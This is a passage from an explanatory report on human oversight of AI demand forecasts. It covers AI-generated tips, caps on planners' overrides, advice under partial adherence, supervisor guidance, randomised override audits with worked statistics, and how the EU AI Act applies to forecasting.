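Suppose players differ from the network in 300 decisions about plating that add no steps, and in 100 decisions about cooking that add two steps each. A tip that corrected the most common difference would be about plating and save no time. The Q method instead picks the tip about cooking, which saves 200 steps. The method is approximate because it assumes that following the tip doesn't much change the situations players end up in.

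Bastani and colleagues tested both kinds of tip and found that, when the kitchen lost its chef, the tip chosen by imitation made players perform worse than those with no tip. Players with the Q tip did as well in their first round without the chef as players without a tip did in their fourth. In an easier version of the game with 1,317 participants, 35% of those with the Q tip reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

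A tip for planners might be "Don't raise the forecast for a promotion that is already on the input list". It could teach planners something they can reuse, whereas players in the Tilburg supply-chain game learned little from a network's unexplained plans. Demand forecasting has no known best strategy, unlike the kitchen game, so a company would have to test its tips on planners before relying on them. Testing is especially important because players in the kitchen game followed a worse but more intuitive tip more readily than the best one.

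### Limits on what planners may change

People are more willing to use a model if they can correct it a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 participants to estimate how 20 students had ranked on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's estimates unchanged and using only their own. Two other groups could adjust the model's estimates if they chose to use it. One could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could replace 10 of the 20 estimates.

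Participants chose the model much more often when they could modify it, and they made better estimates as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could modify it hardly affected their choice. In a third, participants with tight limits on their changes were about as satisfied as those with none, and after receiving feedback they performed better.

A limit on the number of overrides suits planners who know something the model doesn't better than a cap on the size of each override. These results seem to favour a cap, say 10% of the forecast, but the participants had exactly the same information as the model, so their changes could add little. If a planner knows about a promotion that will raise demand from 800 to 1,000, a 10% cap stops her at 880 and leaves an error of 120. With a limit on the number of overrides, she can change a few forecasts by as much as she likes, which gives her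 a reason to save her changes for products she knows something about.

A company could also let planners make most changes without review and check only the risky ones. Large increases are an obvious candidate for review because they were frequent and often wrong at the European grocer, but size alone is a poor criterion. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, in which large adjustments generally improved accuracy and small ones usually reduced it. Planners may often make small changes for no particular reason, but they tend to have a reason for large ones. Reviewers would therefore do better to ask for the reason behind a large increase than simply to block it.

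Some large increases come from confusing forecasts with orders. Fahimnia and colleagues had 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, predict demand for consumer goods. Some worked with a high service level, which is the target share of periods in which the product does not run out. This group tended to forecast too much demand during promotions, although the service level does not affect what customers will want.

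If a planner raises her forecast to guard against running out and the software also allows for the service level, the shop stocks up twice for the same risk, as in the newsvendor example. With normally distributed demand that averages 800 units and has a standard deviation of 200, a service level of 98.5% requires 434 extra units. If the planner and the software both add them, the shop will stock 1,668 units instead of 1,234. Separate boxes for "What will customers buy?" and "How much extra do we want?" would make this mistake less likely and easier to find afterwards.

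### Recommendations that planners follow only in part

Most software recommends whatever would be best if planners followed every recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that this can leave a company worse off than if it had never installed the software. They assume that a person follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what she did before:

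actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × existing practice

The danger arises when one recommendation makes sense only together with another. Suppose a shop earns 100 a week by buying from a local supplier. The software recommends a cheaper supplier abroad and tells the planner to order three weeks ahead. If she does both, the shop earns 110. If she switches supplier but keeps ordering at the last minute, it earns 50. When she follows each recommendation with probability θ, average profit is

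(1 − θ) × 100 + θ × [θ × 110 + (1 − θ) × 50] = 100 − 50θ + 60θ²

At θ = 0.7 that comes to 94.4, less than before she had the software. The advice improves her result only if she follows more than 83% of it. Below that level, the company should recommend that she stay with the local supplier, even though switching would be better if she followed the advice fully. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large. They also give an example where the mixture of human and algorithm does better than either alone, so a higher θ isn't always an improvement.

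Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method finds the best recommendation for a given θ, the probability that a planner follows the advice, and guarantees that results won't fall below existing practice. The company must know θ and what planners would otherwise do, though extensions relax this. The basic model also assumes that planners' overrides don't reflect useful knowledge, so it can understate the value of a well-informed one. They tested the method in simulations, not with planners.

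In a related field example, Alibaba's warehouse software recommended a box for each order, but workers often chose another size. The company changed the recommendations for orders where it expected workers to overrule the software more than half the time. Workers then overruled the software 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

Systems can adjust their advice too much to suit the people using it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes hotel pricing software that exaggerated its recommendations to get managers to change prices more often. Managers still changed them too rarely, and the hotels lost revenue. With an opaque demand forecast, a planner couldn't tell an exaggeration from a real surge in demand. It seems safer to keep the forecast as the system's best estimate and adapt only the order proposal.

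### A supervisor who chooses between planner and AI

Some companies let a supervisor decide whether a planner's change to a forecast takes effect. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments on this arrangement. In the first, supervisors received an overall figure for how often adjustments improved the forecast. This wasn't enough to produce sound choices, as their decisions showed overoptimism and anchoring on the mean.

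The second experiment broke the figure down by the direction and size of the change. The advantage is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 changes, 60 increases and 40 cuts. The increases help 35% of the time and the cuts 65%, so 47 changes help. A supervisor who always chooses the AI is right in the other 53 cases. One who rejects the increases and accepts the cuts is right in 39 + 26 = 65.

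Detailed guidance helps only the supervisors who use it. When the success rates were far apart, more detail led participants to use the guidance more. For a given amount of detail, the gap between the rates had no significant effect on how much they used it. These laboratory results measure the use of guidance, so they don't settle whether a supervisor is worth the extra salary. A supervisor usually knows less than the planner about a particular shop, so unless she contributes information of her own, a computer could apply the rule in the example just as well.

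### An override audit

A company can test its own overrides to find out which ones to restrict. The following audit is hypothetical but uses the same principle as the car-parts and Zalando experiments.

A company's planners propose 300 overrides over several months. For each one, a computer decides at random whether to apply it or keep the system's forecast. The company always applies corrections of obvious data errors, so it leaves them out of the test. It later compares the forecasts used with demand, including an estimate of lost sales if the product ran out. The mean absolute error is 46 units for the 150 applied overrides and 41 units for the 150 cases that kept the system's forecast. The overrides therefore added 5 units of error on average.

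That difference could be due to chance, because the random draw may have put harder products into one group. If the absolute errors in each group have a standard deviation of 40 units, the standard error of the difference is

40 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 4.6

and the 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 9, or from −4 to 14. The data are compatible with overrides that do serious damage and with overrides that help slightly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 units, the company would need about 2,000 overrides. It would need even more if many of them concerned the same event, such as one bank holiday, because their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

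For forecast error alone, the company can make a more precise comparison, because it has both the planner's forecast and the system's for all 300 products. Suppose the difference between the two errors for each product again averages 5, with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is then 25 / √300, or 1.4, and the interval runs from about 2 to 8. This would be good evidence that the overrides made the forecasts worse. The company still needs the random assignment to measure the effect on sales, stock and profit, because it can only observe the results of the order it actually placed.

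The average may also conceal some good overrides. If planners record a reason before they know the outcome, the company can split the results:

| Type of override | Number applied / withheld | Error if applied | Error if withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase, no specific reason | 40 / 40 | 72 | 45 | +27 |
| Large increase, named local event | 20 / 20 | 45 | 60 | −15 |
| Large cut | 30 / 30 | 32 | 39 | −7 |
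| Small change either way | 60 / 60 | 36 | 33 | +3 |

Most of the harm comes from large increases without a specific reason. If the company stopped only these, overrides would reduce the average error across all 300 cases by 2.2 units instead of raising it by 5.

The estimates for the smaller groups are less certain. With the same standard deviation of 40, the interval is 27 ± 18 for the unexplained increases, which excludes zero, and −15 ± 25 for the increases with a named event, which includes it. Even if overrides had no effect in any of the four groups, there would be a 19% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The company should choose the groups before it sees the results, then confirm the pattern with new overrides. Planners will also learn quickly that citing a "local event" gets a change approved, so somebody should check occasionally that the events took place.

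### Bad forecasts that nobody changed

To find bad forecasts that planners accepted, a company could have a second planner review a random sample of 200 accepted forecasts before demand is known. An audit of overrides would not include these forecasts. If the second planner's changes would have reduced the error, the first planner probably missed something. Picking out the largest errors afterwards is less reliable, because demand sometimes jumps for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

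The company could also check how well planners catch mistakes by putting 20 deliberately faulty forecasts into the queue, for example with a promotion missing, and making sure that none leads to a real order. If planners catch six, their detection rate is 30%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%, so the company would have to repeat the test before concluding much about a new screen or training course.

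The acceptance rate, which is the easiest figure for software to report, can't replace these checks. In the reordering example, planners A and B accepted the same share of proposals, but only B rejected mostly bad ones.

A rising acceptance rate also doesn't show that oversight is improving. Planners may accept more forecasts because the forecasts have got better, because respected colleagues helped to build the model, or because they have stopped checking, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seemed to do when the advice was more accurate. If planners accept every forecast, the company pays for a review that doesn't change the results. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* makes the same point about the loan experiment, where people could add value only by disagreeing with the algorithm.

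### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. By this standard, letting people reject the system's output is not enough if they can't tell when they should.

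Ordinary demand forecasting almost certainly falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main high-risk areas, such as recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and sales forecasting is not among them. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function.

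A system that forecasts electricity demand to prevent dangerous overloads might be an exception, because it could count as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Companies that audit overrides should also be careful about how they use the results. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the high-risk uses, so an AI system that scored planners on their overrides could be high-risk even though the forecasting system is not.

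The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, a law can be in force before regulators can enforce its obligations, so the dates that matter to companies are those on which the obligations apply:

| Obligation | Applies from | Relevance to a shop's demand forecasts |
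|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Applies to providers of chatbots for planners |
| Rules for high-risk uses, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | Normally none |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Normally none |

According to Legal 500, the rules cover high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and separate provisions apply to public authorities.

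The literacy obligation is the most likely to affect planners now. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since the amendment they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A company could use training to teach planners which inputs its model uses, what information it leaves out and how often their past overrides have helped.
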